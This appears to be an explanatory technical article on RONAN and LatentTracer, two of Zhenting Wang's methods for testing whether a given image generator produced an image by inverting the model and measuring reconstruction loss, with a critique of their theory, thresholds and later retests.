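# Zhenting Wang on tracing AI-generated images to their source model without watermarks

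## Finding out which model made an image

Origin attribution is the task of deciding whether a particular generative model, a program that has learned from example images how to make new ones, produced a particular image. Many methods depend on a mark that somebody put into the image beforehand. Zhenting Wang was first author of two papers that introduced methods that don't need one. RONAN appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, and LatentTracer at the conference ICML in 2024. In both methods, the person checking the image (the "inspector") measures how closely the model can reproduce it.

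Wang began a doctorate at Rutgers University in 2021 under Shiqing Ma and Dimitris Metaxas, and did part of the work on both papers as an intern at Sony AI under Lingjuan Lyu. Ma, Lyu and Chen Chen of Sony AI co-authored both. Wang's CV from that time (Wang, 2023) lists mostly papers on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a neural network. Two of them are about recovering the trigger by working backwards from the finished network. Wang has since moved to Accenture and turned to agents built on large language models. This newer work includes MCP-Bench, a test of how well those agents use tools.

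Wang, Chen and colleagues define the task formally in *Where Did I Come From?* (2023). An image x is a "belonging" of a model M if it is in X_M, the set of images M can output, and a "non-belonging" otherwise. Non-belongings therefore include photographs and the output of every other model. The inspector needs an algorithm B that takes the pair (M, x) and returns 0 for a belonging and 1 for a non-belonging. Read strictly, the definition of a belonging covers any image M could output, whether or not anyone has generated it. The experiments use images that M actually generated as the belongings.

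Tracing an image to its source model is different from detecting AI images in general. A detector separates real pictures from synthetic ones using traces such as noise patterns, frequency signals or texture, and even a perfect one would label images from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney the same way. Tracing also differs from choosing the most likely source from a list of candidates, as Albright and McCloskey (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2020) did, because that method always picks a model, even for a photograph.

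### From an input to pixels, and back

An image generator is a function that takes an input and returns pixels. In the simplest kind, a neural network turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and different numbers give a different picture. A text-to-image model takes a written prompt plus random noise. Many generators draw extra random numbers along the way, but those can count as part of the input too. If the whole input is fixed, the generator produces the same picture every time.

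Stable Diffusion and many other current generators split the work in two. They contain an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together: an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that array. The small array is the latent. To make a new picture the model first produces a latent and then decodes it, which is cheaper than working on full-size pixels throughout. Wang, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?*, write this as

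x = D(C(p, n)),

where p is the prompt, n is the noise, C is the process that produces the latent and D is the decoder. In Stable Diffusion, C is a diffusion process, which starts from noise and removes it step by step while the prompt steers the result. Models with this two-part design go by the name of latent generative models. The design has lasted: a paper of November 2026 by a different Wang, Chao Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, studies seven of them, from Stable Diffusion 1 to FLUX.2.

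Inversion is the attempt to go the other way, from a finished image to an input that would produce it. A generator does not normally run in reverse, so the inspector has to search. The search starts with a guess i, runs the model on it, compares the output M(i) with the image x, adjusts i so that the two come a little closer, and repeats until the improvement stops. In symbols, the search looks for

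i⋆ = argminᵢ L(M(i), x),

the input whose output lies nearest to x. L is a measure of distance between two images, usually the mean squared error: subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. The distance that remains at the end, L(M(i⋆), x), is the reconstruction loss. A loss of zero would mean an exact copy.

This loss should help show whether the model made the image. If it did, at least one input reproduces the image exactly, so a good enough search should bring the loss close to zero. For an image from another source, there may be no such input, and the closest copy will probably differ from the original. The test therefore depends on how good the search is and how close to zero the loss can get for images the model didn't make.

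Each adjustment follows the gradient, which gives, for every number in the input, how the distance would change if that number rose slightly. The new guess is the old one minus a small multiple of the gradient:

i ← i − lr · ∂L/∂i,

with lr, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, the learned numbers inside its networks, and the ability to follow a calculation through them. This is white-box access. A website that takes a prompt and returns a picture gives only black-box access, and gradient-based inversion cannot run on it.

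Wang and colleagues defend the white-box assumption by arguing that the inspector will often be the model's owner. That seems right for a company checking whether an image came from its own system, but an outsider who suspects a closed commercial model can't get the weights RONAN needs. In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues criticize candidate-list methods for needing the weights of every model on the list. The same criticism applies to RONAN, though less severely, because it needs only the weights of the model under inspection.

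### Marks, fingerprints and classifiers

Most of the alternatives are what Chao Wang and colleagues call proactive, meaning that someone attaches an identifier before the image is released. The best known is the watermark, an invisible signal in the pixels that a matching detector can read. A provider can add it to the finished image or build it into the generation process, for example by shaping the initial noise.

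Signed metadata is a record stored in the image file alongside the pixels, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only existing technology that meets the European criteria for such records. A copy of only the pixels does not include the record.

A third option is to train a fingerprint into the model, so that every image it makes carries the fingerprint. Yu and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator. They altered its convolutional filters and trained it together with a classifier that reads the fingerprint. Other schemes fine-tune only the decoder.

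Wang and co-authors object mainly that these identifiers have to be added during training or generation, so an image from a model whose makers added none has nothing to check. Many such models are already in circulation, and changing them now would not mark the images they have already made. In both papers, they also warn that the extra steps may lower image quality, but their argument does not depend on this.

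A stronger objection is that a watermark does not prove which model made an image, because two different models can use the same one. Wang and colleagues think this weakens it as evidence in court. Someone can also steal a watermark and put it on their own images to pass as another source. In the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues cite published attacks of this type, including work by Jovanović and colleagues on stealing watermarks and an earlier paper on forging them.

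A classifier can be trained to sort images by source, with one class for each model. It can learn from images that an unmodified generator has already produced, and for that reason Chao Wang and colleagues count classifiers among the passive methods, with RONAN and LatentTracer. The 2024 paper goes too far in grouping classifiers with watermarks and fingerprints as methods that need extra steps during training or generation. Chao Wang and colleagues seem to have a better objection, which is that such classifiers do well on the kinds of images they were trained on but poorly on others.

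Wang and colleagues define two requirements in their 2023 paper. A method is "alteration-free" if it requires no extra operation or modification during training or image generation, and "model-agnostic" if it works on image generators of different types and architectures. By their comparison, watermarks are model-agnostic but alter image generation, while fingerprints read by a classifier alter training and work mainly for GANs. They present RONAN as the first method to meet both requirements.

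Watermarks and signatures still have advantages. Reading a watermark or verifying a signature is quick, whereas inversion requires a new optimisation for every image, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that it may take more computation than watermarks and classifiers. Checking a mark also doesn't require the generator's weights, so a provider can distribute a detector, or run one as a web service, and keep the model private. The evidence is easier to explain too, because a valid signature is either present or absent, while a reconstruction loss has to be compared with a threshold. If the provider cooperates and the mark survives, there seems to be little reason to choose inversion.

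### What the law requires in 2026

Providers now have legal reasons to cooperate. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires them to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect the output as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December, which has just passed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, sets out one way to comply, which the Commission describes as voluntary. For images, signatories generally apply both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and offer a way to detect them. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) requires providers of image, video and audio generators with over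 a million monthly visitors or users to offer a free detection tool. They must also embed a hidden, or "latent", disclosure in the content and give users the option of a visible one. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, after a delay from 1 January, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Senator Josh Becker's office gives the start date as 1 August in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), and says the duties of large online platforms begin in January 2027 and those of capture device makers in 2028.

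These rules are more about whether an image is artificial than about which model made it. The Code requires a signatory's detection tool to recognise output from that signatory's own system, which narrows the source. But it only encourages signatories to record the names of the system and the provider in the metadata, and lets them decide whether to include the model's version number.

The Code also gives a small role to fingerprinting and logging. Fingerprinting here means perceptual hashing, in which a provider stores a condensed description of each output and later checks a suspect image against those descriptions. It is unrelated to fingerprints trained into a model. The law firm Freshfields notes that the first draft required both fingerprinting and logging "where necessary". In the final text both are optional, and neither is enough by itself.

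Wang's methods fit best under another heading in the Commission's Code, forensic detection, which covers any technique that needs no prior marking. Signatories may add it to catch images whose marks have been removed. It is also optional because, according to the Code, such mechanisms "were not deemed mature enough" at the time of publication to meet the Act's quality requirements. Signatories who use them may restrict the results to verified experts.

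That verdict covers forensic detection as a whole, and many images still fall outside every marking rule. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), content already in circulation before 2 August 2026 needs no retroactive mark. Rules are also harder to enforce on openly released models. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a provider who learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The European Code asks signatories to prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but for free and open-source models a notice in the documentation is enough. Someone who ignores the notice can release images without metadata, and if the watermark is also missing or damaged, an inspector has only the pixels to work with.

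## RONAN (2023): testing how well a model can reproduce an image

RONAN, short for "Reverse-engineering-based OrigiN AttributioN", uses reconstruction loss to decide whether a particular model made an image. The inspector inverts that model on the suspect image, then divides the remaining loss by the loss from inverting a second, unrelated model on the same image. The inspector compares this score with the scores of 100 images generated beforehand with the inspected model. If the suspect image's score is not unusually high, the inspector concludes that the model made it.

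### The search

Wang and colleagues write A(M, x) for the reconstruction loss. They search with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each number. The example commands they published with their code run 1,500 steps per image.

For most of the models, the search varies the initial random noise. For Stable Diffusion v2, it varies the latent that goes into the decoder, so it skips the prompt and the diffusion process. LatentTracer later built a whole method on this idea.

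Wang and co-authors also tried reversing the diffusion process, with poor results. On a 40-image test with dog pictures, the decoder search reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for reversing the diffusion steps and 62.5% for a refinement that guesses the prompt with a captioning model. The 55.5% figure can't be exactly right for 40 images, but the gap is large either way. Errors build up over the reversed steps, and a guessed caption rarely matches the prompt the user typed.

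### A theorem about perfect searches

Wang and colleagues justify the approach with a theorem. Suppose the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the search always finds the lowest possible loss. Then

A(M, x′) > A(M, x)

for every belonging x and every non-belonging x′. The proof takes a few lines. Some input i produced x, so M(i) = x and the distance between them is zero. A perfect search finds that input, or another just as good, so A(M, x) = 0. No input produces x′, so every attempt leaves some distance and A(M, x′) > 0.

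This is correct, but it nearly restates the definitions and sets no minimum size for the difference. Changing one colour value in one pixel of a 512-by-512 image made by Stable Diffusion, by the smallest possible step, may well produce a non-belonging. But with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error between the two images is about 0.00000000002, which is too small for any usable threshold to separate them.

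The loss doesn't reach zero for real belongings either. Albright and McCloskey (2019) point out in *Source Generator Attribution via Inversion* that saving an image rounds its pixel values, so even the right input gives only a near match. Strictly, the saved file may no longer be a belonging. But rounding typically leaves an error of only a few millionths, while one of Wang's examples, a dog picture made by Stable Diffusion v2, ended with a loss of 0.0005. Most of that loss probably comes from the search for the input.

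A generator could also be too flexible for the theorem to be useful. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On Attribution of Deepfakes*, argue that certain GANs can generate any image if their input contains enough randomness. Such a model has no non-belongings, so the theorem would still hold but wouldn't help the inspector.

Wang and co-authors tested one version of this worry, that a model could learn its training photos so well that they became belongings. They trained variational autoencoders, a simple type of generator, on just ten handwritten digits. Even with 1,000 neurons in the hidden layer, the network could not reproduce the digits exactly. This is some evidence that real photos seldom fall inside a model's output set, but an inspector also needs to know how far outside they fall.

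The assumption of a perfect search fails in practice, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, where every small step makes the match worse although a much better match exists elsewhere. They therefore replace the theorem with a weaker condition,

P(A(M, x′) > A(M, x)) ≥ λ,

with λ at, say, 90%. For randomly chosen images, the probability on the left is the quantity known as AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Whether it is high enough for a given model is a question for experiments.

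### Correcting for difficult images

A blank wall is easier to copy than a crowd, whichever model does the copying. A raw loss therefore mixes up two things: whether the model made the image, and how complicated the image is. RONAN's calibration divides by the loss of a reference model M_r:

A′(M, x) = A(M, x) / A(M_r, x).

The default reference is a consistency model trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Consistency models are related to diffusion models and can generate an image in a single step.

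Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two pictures of Shiba dogs, a photo from the internet and an image generated by Stable Diffusion v2. The raw loss on Stable Diffusion was 0.0078 for the photo and 0.0005 for the generated image. On the reference model, the losses were 0.029 and 0.022. The calibrated losses are 0.0078 / 0.029 ≈ 0.27 for the photo and 0.0005 / 0.022 ≈ 0.023 for the generated image. Calibration narrows the gap here from about 16-fold to 12-fold because the photo was harder for the reference model to reproduce.

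Calibration makes more difference for two other non-belongings, which had raw losses of 0.0038 and 0.0028. Those losses make the second look more like Stable Diffusion's work, but it was also much easier for the reference model to reproduce. After calibration, the losses are 0.17 and 0.28, which reverses the order.

The direct evidence for calibration is limited. In the dog test, which used 20 photos and 20 generated images, calibration raised accuracy from 75% to 87.5%, a net gain of five images. False positives fell from seven to three, and missed generated images fell from three to two.

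Wang and co-authors varied the reference on StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN trained on tiny CIFAR-10 photos, and the choice seemed to matter little. Three reference models gave 95% to 97%, and so did a simple entropy measure that needs no second inversion. The choice may matter more for Stable Diffusion, since RONAN separates StyleGAN2-ADA easily anyway.

### Where the threshold lies

The inspector still has to decide how high a calibrated loss is too high. The 100 known belongings supply a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the inspector has to compute these only once per model. RONAN then borrows a cutoff from Grubbs' test, a standard procedure for finding an outlier in a set of measurements. The image counts as a belonging if

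(A′(M, x) − μ) / σ < ((N − 1) / √N) · √( t² / (N − 2 + t²) ).

N is the number of known belongings. The value t is the point on Student's t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom that has probability α/N above it, where α is 0.05 by default. With N = 100, t is about 3.39 and the right-hand side is 9.9 × √(11.5 / 109.5) ≈ 3.2. An image therefore passes unless its calibrated loss is more than 3.2 standard deviations above the average for known belongings.

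Wang and colleagues report calibrated losses of 0.016 to 0.029 for four Stable Diffusion belongings. If those four were typical, μ would be 0.021, σ about 0.006 and the threshold about 0.04. The four non-belongings they show have losses of 0.07 to 0.28, so all four would exceed the threshold.

Wang and co-authors state the test's null hypothesis backwards, as "x is a non-belonging", which a low loss would reject. The usual null hypothesis, given in NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, is that the data contain no outliers. For RONAN, that would mean the suspect image comes from the same population as the 100 belongings. The formula only makes sense with the usual hypothesis, because it uses the μ and σ of belongings and no information about non-belongings.

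This matters to anyone relying on a match. Setting α = 0.05 limits how often RONAN misses images the model made, but a reader of the paper's version would think it limits how often RONAN wrongly links an image to the model. Lowering α to 0.01 makes these false matches more likely, because it raises the cutoff to 3.6 standard deviations and lets more outside images pass. The rate of false matches depends on how well the model can copy images it didn't make, and only a test on such images can measure it.

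### Too many misses

If the calibrated losses of belongings followed a normal distribution, fewer than one in a thousand would be more than 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Yet RONAN misses 3 to 5 of every 100 belongings in the main tests. When Wang and colleagues retested it in 2024, it missed 16 to 27 out of 500, about the same rate.

Failed searches are one possible cause. If a few searches get stuck, their losses will be far above the rest, giving the distribution a long upper tail. Zhang and colleagues found that most of their own errors arose this way, even with three random starts per image. At most about 9% of any distribution's values can be that far above its mean, so a miss rate of 3 to 5% is possible, but only if the losses are very skewed.

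But stuck searches should affect some models more than others. Of the 143 errors that Zhang and colleagues counted, 120 involved images from StyleGAN and only one involved an image from ProgressiveGAN. RONAN's miss rate, however, hardly changes from model to model. In every test with 100 of a model's own images, it correctly identified 95, 96 or 97. Even if the true detection rate were exactly 96% for every model, more than four in ten random samples of that size should fall outside that range.

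A simpler explanation is that the experiments used a lower cutoff than the formula gives. For example, using α instead of α/N would lower it to about 1.6 standard deviations, which excludes 5% of a normal distribution. The narrow range might also mean that the cutoff was calculated from the same images it was tested on. The instructions published with the code don't confirm either explanation, because they include commands for the reconstructions but not for the threshold test. If the experiments did use a lower cutoff, the published formula would miss fewer of the model's own images than the paper reports and produce more false positives.

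### Results on eleven models

The experiments use eleven generators, eight as inspected models and three only as sources of non-belongings. Most tests compare 100 belongings with 100 non-belongings. Wang and colleagues report an average true positive rate of 96.07% with a false positive rate of around 5%. In a May preprint, *Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had covered eight models and reported 95.70%.

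The averages hide a wide range of false positives, as a selection of the tests shows.

| Inspected model | Source of non-belongings | Missed belongings | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, trained on CIFAR-10 | Its training photos | 4 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 98.0% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, trained on CIFAR-10 | TransGAN | 5 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 94.5% |
| Consistency model, trained on ImageNet | Its training photos | 4 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 86.0% |
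| Consistency model, trained on ImageNet | Photos it had not seen | 4 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 92.5% |
| Consistency model, trained on ImageNet | Same design, trained on LSUN | 5 of 100 | 13 of 100 | 91.0% |
| ControlGAN, trained on bird photos | StackGAN-v2 | 4 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 89.5% |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Dog photos from the internet | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 87.5% |

The near-perfect scores come from small models trained on CIFAR-10, whose photos are only 32 pixels square. RONAN was still 96.5% accurate at telling apart images from two similar DCGANs, one trained on all of CIFAR-10 and the other on a random 90% of it. On larger and more varied images, RONAN wrongly attributes more outside images to the model being tested. For the consistency model, accuracy was lowest when the outside images were the model's own training photos, which makes sense because it was trained to imitate them.

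Wang and co-authors tested the consistency model, which is RONAN's default reference. Dividing a model's loss by itself always gives 1, so they must have used a different reference for those tests, but they don't name it.

For Stable Diffusion v2, the most relevant model on the list today, the dog test is too small to give a precise accuracy. A score of 35 out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 96%, and all 20 of the model's own images came from one prompt, "A cute Shiba on the grass." A larger test used 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion v2 and 1,000 from DeepFloyd IF, with prompts from a public website, and reached 91.6%. DeepFloyd generates pixels directly, without a latent decoder, so its design is fairly different from Stable Diffusion v2's. In the 2024 retest, RONAN scored close to chance against other latent models with a similar design.

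RONAN is also slow. On one Quadro RTX 6000 graphics card, processing an image took about 17 seconds for DCGAN, 154 for the consistency model and 605 for Stable Diffusion v2. For Stable Diffusion v2, processing the 100 images known to come from the model takes about 17 hours, although the inspector has to do this only once.

### The comparison with candidate lists

Researchers had used inversion for attribution before 2023. Albright and McCloskey inverted every generator on a list and picked the one with the lowest loss, trying 10 or 20 random starts per image. On 1,500 faces from three GANs, they were right for 95% of the ProGAN images and all of the others. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method but compared features from an image-recognition network instead of raw pixels. They reached 97.62% accuracy on 6,000 faces, also from three GANs.

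Wang and co-authors tested RONAN and the two older methods on distinguishing Stable Diffusion v2's images from StyleGAN2-ADA's, and then from a consistency model's. RONAN was 94.5% accurate in the first test and 92.5% in the second. Both older methods were 50% accurate in each test because they attributed all 200 images to Stable Diffusion.

This is probably because Stable Diffusion's decoder can copy almost anything fairly well. When searching for an input that reproduces the picture, the method can adjust one number for every 48 colour values. For ProGAN at full resolution, it can adjust only 512 numbers to match more than three million colour values. Picking the model with the lowest loss will therefore favour Stable Diffusion even for images it didn't make.

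The paper's own examples fit this. For a choice between two generators i and j, Albright and McCloskey defined a confidence score,

S = (L_j − L_i) / (L_j + L_i),

where each L is the lowest loss that generator reached. Generator i wins if S is above zero. If r stands for the ratio L_i / L_j, this is the same as S = (1 − r) / (1 + r), so i wins whenever r is below 1. But r is also RONAN's calibrated loss, with j as the reference model. In all eight Stable Diffusion examples r is at most 0.28, so the older rule would choose Stable Diffusion over the consistency model every time, including for the four pictures it didn't make. RONAN would put the cutoff near 0.04.

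So RONAN mainly adds a cutoff learned from known belongings, which the older methods didn't get in this comparison. Albright and McCloskey had already tested a range of cutoffs on S in their experiments with handwritten digits, so it would have been easy to give the older methods the same 100 images. Wang and colleagues also say that RONAN needed access only to the inspected model, while its rivals had access to both models. But if they kept their default reference model in the second test, RONAN was also inverting a consistency model, quite possibly the one that made the non-belongings.

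It is still a valid objection that a method choosing from a list of candidates always picks one, even when the true model is missing. When Zhang and colleagues left the true model off the list, their method usually picked another with the same architecture.

A closer rival, *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (2023) by Mike Laszkiewicz and colleagues, appeared at about the same time. It also tests whether one particular model made an image, but inverts only the model's last layer. Wang and co-authors call its performance promising but object that it needs a last layer that can run in reverse, which excludes models whose last layer uses ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero. They add that its assumptions about a model's architecture exclude many modern diffusion models. They did not test the two methods against each other.

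## LatentTracer (2024): searching only the decoder

Like RONAN, LatentTracer tests an image by its reconstruction loss. But it searches only the decoder for every model, while RONAN did so only for Stable Diffusion v2. It also starts the search from the encoder's estimate instead of random numbers, and it leaves out calibration.

### Leaving out the prompt, the noise and the sampler

The user of a latent generative model shapes an image by writing the prompt, picking or accepting the random noise, and selecting a sampler, the procedure that turns the noise into a latent step by step. DDIM and DPM-Solver, two common samplers for Stable Diffusion, can turn the same prompt and noise into different latents. An inspector who has only the finished image knows none of these choices. Wang and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between making an image and tracing it.

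The decoder has no such settings. It is the same network for every user, and it always turns the same latent into the same pixels. In the formula x = D(C(p, n)), LatentTracer therefore ignores C, the process that produces the latent, and looks for

a⋆ = argminₐ L(D(a), x),

the latent a whose decoded image lies nearest to x. This also makes each step cheaper, because the gradient has to pass through one network instead of a long chain of denoising steps.

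The inspector now tests whether the model's decoder produced the image. This shows whether the model itself produced it only if no other model uses the same decoder, so Wang and colleagues restrict the method to models with their own autoencoder.

### Starting from the encoder

The inspector first runs the image through the model's encoder to get a starting latent a = E(x). The inspector then takes 100 gradient steps on this latent and compares the remaining loss with a threshold from the same Grubbs formula that RONAN uses.

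Wang and colleagues measured how far the encoder's starting point and a random one were from the true latent, the one the model had decoded to produce the image. Over 100 images from Stable Diffusion v1-5, the average distance was 1.930 from a random start and 0.019 from the encoder's. For v2-base, the distances were 1.844 and 0.014. Stable Diffusion scales its latents to a variance of roughly 1, so two unrelated latents would have a mean squared difference of about 2. If the reported distances are mean squared differences, a random start is about as far from the true latent as an unrelated latent would be.

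They also started searches at several distances from the true latent. The closer ones converged faster and ended with a lower loss, so a poor starting point makes the search less accurate as well as slower. Starting from the encoder's output cut the average time per image from 88.1 to 21.8 seconds for v1-5, and from 120.7 to 30.3 seconds for Kandinsky 2.1, a text-to-image model with a different kind of autoencoder. Almost all of the saving comes from needing 100 steps instead of 400; on v1-5, each step takes about 0.22 seconds either way.

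Wang and colleagues tested whether the inspector could skip the search and simply encode and decode the image once. On 500 images from v2-base and 500 from v1-5, with v2-base as the inspected model, the two sets of losses overlapped heavily. The encoder only estimates the latent, because it is trained to produce latents that decode to a good copy, which doesn't require recovering the exact latent behind a generated image. Even the model's own images therefore come back with some error, which can hide the difference between them and outside images. The gradient steps remove much of that error. One of the model's own images has an exact latent close to the starting point, so its loss can keep falling, while the loss for an outside image should level off sooner. With the search added, the two sets of losses for the same 1,000 images separated almost completely.

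### A watermark that nobody added

Wang and colleagues conclude that images from latent generative models may be "naturally watermarked" by the decoder. The decoder can reproduce its own output more closely than other images, and this works as a mark of origin even though nobody embedded one.

The best evidence for the claim comes from a test on different types of autoencoder. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 real photos per model, passed them through the autoencoder once, and treated the results as the model's own images. The original photos served as the outside images, so the two sets showed the same scenes and differed only in the pass through the decoder. LatentTracer was 98.2% accurate for the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion v1-5, 97.5% for a VQ-VAE, which rounds each part of the latent to an entry in a fixed list, and 98.4% for a ViT-VQGAN. Wang and colleagues count the ViT-VQGAN result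 as evidence that the method works on autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, but that goes too far because no autoregressive process generated any of the images.

The word "watermark" is also a bit misleading. A natural trace contains no message or key, and LatentTracer needs white-box access to detect it. A designer can make an artificial watermark as strong as the image quality allows, but a natural trace depends on the decoder being bad at reconstructing images from other sources, so it could weaken as decoders improve.

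### Tests on four models

The main experiments use six models: Stable Diffusion v1-4, v1-5, v2-base, v2-1 and XL (SDXL), and Kandinsky 2.1. Each model generated ten images for each of 50 prompts from a public website. Each test used LatentTracer to separate 500 images generated by the inspected model from 500 generated by another model.

Across 17 such pairings, LatentTracer's average accuracy was 93.4%, against about 51% for RONAN. RONAN accepted at least 422 of the 500 outside images in every test, so it labeled nearly everything a match. LatentTracer missed 18 to 26 of the inspected model's own images per test, but its false positives varied far more. It accepted none of the images from v1-4 or v1-5 when the inspected model was v2-base, but 85 of the 500 from SDXL when the inspected model was v1-5. SDXL's images caused the most false positives for every inspected model. LatentTracer's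 AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99 throughout, so its accuracy doesn't depend on a lucky choice of threshold.

LatentTracer did even better at telling generated images from real photos, averaging 97.9% accuracy with at most 10 false positives in 500. The photos came from LAION, a collection that many text-to-image models trained on, and their captions served as the prompts for the generated images.

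Only four of the six models served as the inspected model: v1-4, v1-5, v2-base and Kandinsky. The other two, v2-1 and SDXL, only supplied outside images. Wang and colleagues also treat v1-4 and v1-5 as sharing an autoencoder, so the main results test the method on only three distinct decoders.

They also compared LatentTracer with the method of Laszkiewicz and colleagues in *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion*. That method estimates the values that entered the model's last layer, choosing those closest to the model's average. It then trains an anomaly detector on such values, using images from the model and from one other source. Estimating the values took about seven seconds per Stable Diffusion image. With v2-base as the inspected model, LatentTracer scored 97.8% to 98.2% and the older method 90.6% to 92.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap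 to the information in the layers that the older method doesn't use.

This comparison may not be fair. Three of the four scores for the older method match, after rounding, those that Laszkiewicz and colleagues had published for v2-1. If Wang and colleagues copied them, the two methods were tested on different models and different images. That could matter a lot, because LatentTracer later performed much worse on v2-1 than on v2-base.

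### The retest on eight models

In *AEDR*, published in the 2026 AAAI proceedings, Chao Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested RONAN, LatentTracer and a new method of their own on eight models. They used the official code for both older methods and again compared 500 images with 500 others. Against images from other models, LatentTracer averaged 70.4% and RONAN 50.3%. Against real photos, LatentTracer averaged 66.7% and RONAN 52.2%.

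The table gives each model's average over all its tests, including the one with photos.

| Inspected model | Image width in pixels | RONAN | LatentTracer | AEDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 512 | 49.4% | 91.4% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion v2-base | 512 | 52.7% | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 512 | 48.9% | 93.1% | 82.9% |
| Stable Diffusion v2-1 | 768 | 49.9% | 61.7% | 99.7% |
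| SDXL | 1,024 | 51.5% | 64.0% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,024 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 96.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 1,024 | 52.3% | 52.1% | 96.7% |
| VQ-Diffusion | 256 | 49.9% | 54.4% | 90.9% |

LatentTracer's 2024 results against other generators hold up well. Its averages for v1-5, v2-base and Kandinsky are within half a percentage point of those calculated from the original paper's figures. The results on photos are less stable. LatentTracer wrongly accepted 83, 29 and 83 of the 500 photos for these three models, compared with 9, 6 and 0 in 2024, although both sets of photos came from LAION.

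LatentTracer performs poorly on the other five models, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX it is close to guessing. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the inspected model, it accepted 478 of the model's own 500 images and all 500 from SDXL, so a match does not help an inspector identify the source.

Chao Wang's group has an interest in the older methods doing badly, but a separate comparison also found them weak. *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses* (2026) tested how often methods could pick an image's source from eight candidates, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. LatentTracer identified 59% of SDXL's images, 67% of SDXL-Turbo's and 79% of those from PixArt-α, another latent model. RONAN identified 35% to 55% on the same three. LatentTracer therefore does better than chance on newer models, but not well enough to rely on.

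### Are better decoders to blame?

Chao Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. Newer models have decoders that can reproduce almost any image, so the losses are tiny even for images the model didn't generate. LatentTracer also doesn't correct for how hard an image is to reproduce, so these small losses depend more on the image's complexity than on its source.

There is decent evidence that LatentTracer tends to fail on models with low losses. The AEDR paper lists the losses of four sample images on all eight models. For three of the four, the three highest losses come from v1-5, v2-base and Kandinsky, the only models on which LatentTracer works. But the difference in losses is smaller than the paper suggests. Its text gives losses of about 0.001 for these three models and 0.00001 for FLUX, a hundredfold difference, whereas in the four examples FLUX's loss is only about 2 to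 19 times lower than v1-5's.

Stronger decoders are a less plausible cause, because LatentTracer scores differently on two models that appear to share a decoder. It scores 96.4% on v2-base and 61.7% on v2-1, but according to the AEDR paper their autoencoders are identical. The 2024 paper also treats them as sharing one, and leaves out that pairing for this reason.

One difference is image size. In the retest, v2-base works at 512 pixels and v2-1 at 768, and the four sample images have losses three to four times lower on v2-1. LatentTracer does well on all three 512-pixel models and badly on all four larger ones. VQ-Diffusion, at 256 pixels, is the exception. In a later benchmark by Chao Wang and colleagues, LatentTracer reached an AUROC of 0.998 on Stable Diffusion 2.1-base, the 512-pixel version of v2-1, but only 0.54 to 0.77 on five newer models. These results are consistent with an effect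 of image size, but they don't show how size would make tracing harder, and in the newer models decoder quality rises along with size.

The setup may also have contributed to LatentTracer's lowest scores, which were on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. For their timing test, Chao Wang and colleagues ran both models in bf16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits. If they did the same in the accuracy test, rounding could have hidden the small improvements that the search depends on.

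RONAN has the calibration step that LatentTracer lacks, dividing by a reference model's loss, but it still failed on every model, including those that LatentTracer handles well. Calibration alone is therefore not enough. But RONAN also starts its search from random numbers, so its failure can't show what calibration would do after a good search. Adding RONAN's division to LatentTracer and running it on FLUX would test this, but neither paper reports doing so. Calibration seems worth trying. When Wang and colleagues looked at LatentTracer's mistakes in 2024, they suspected that very bright images were causing false positives and complex shapes were causing misses. Both brightness and complexity affect how hard an image is to copy.

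### Reconstructing the image twice

AEDR, short for "AutoEncoder Double-Reconstruction", gives up the gradient search. The inspector passes the image x through the autoencoder to get a copy x* = D(E(x)), then passes the copy through again to get x** = D(E(x*)). The score starts from the ratio of the two losses,

t = L(x*, x) / L(x**, x*).

The decoder produced the first copy, which has almost the same content as the original. The second loss therefore estimates how much the autoencoder would lose on one of its own images of the same scene. If the original also came from this decoder, the two losses should be similar and t should be close to 1. If it came from elsewhere, the first pass has to change it more, so t will be higher.

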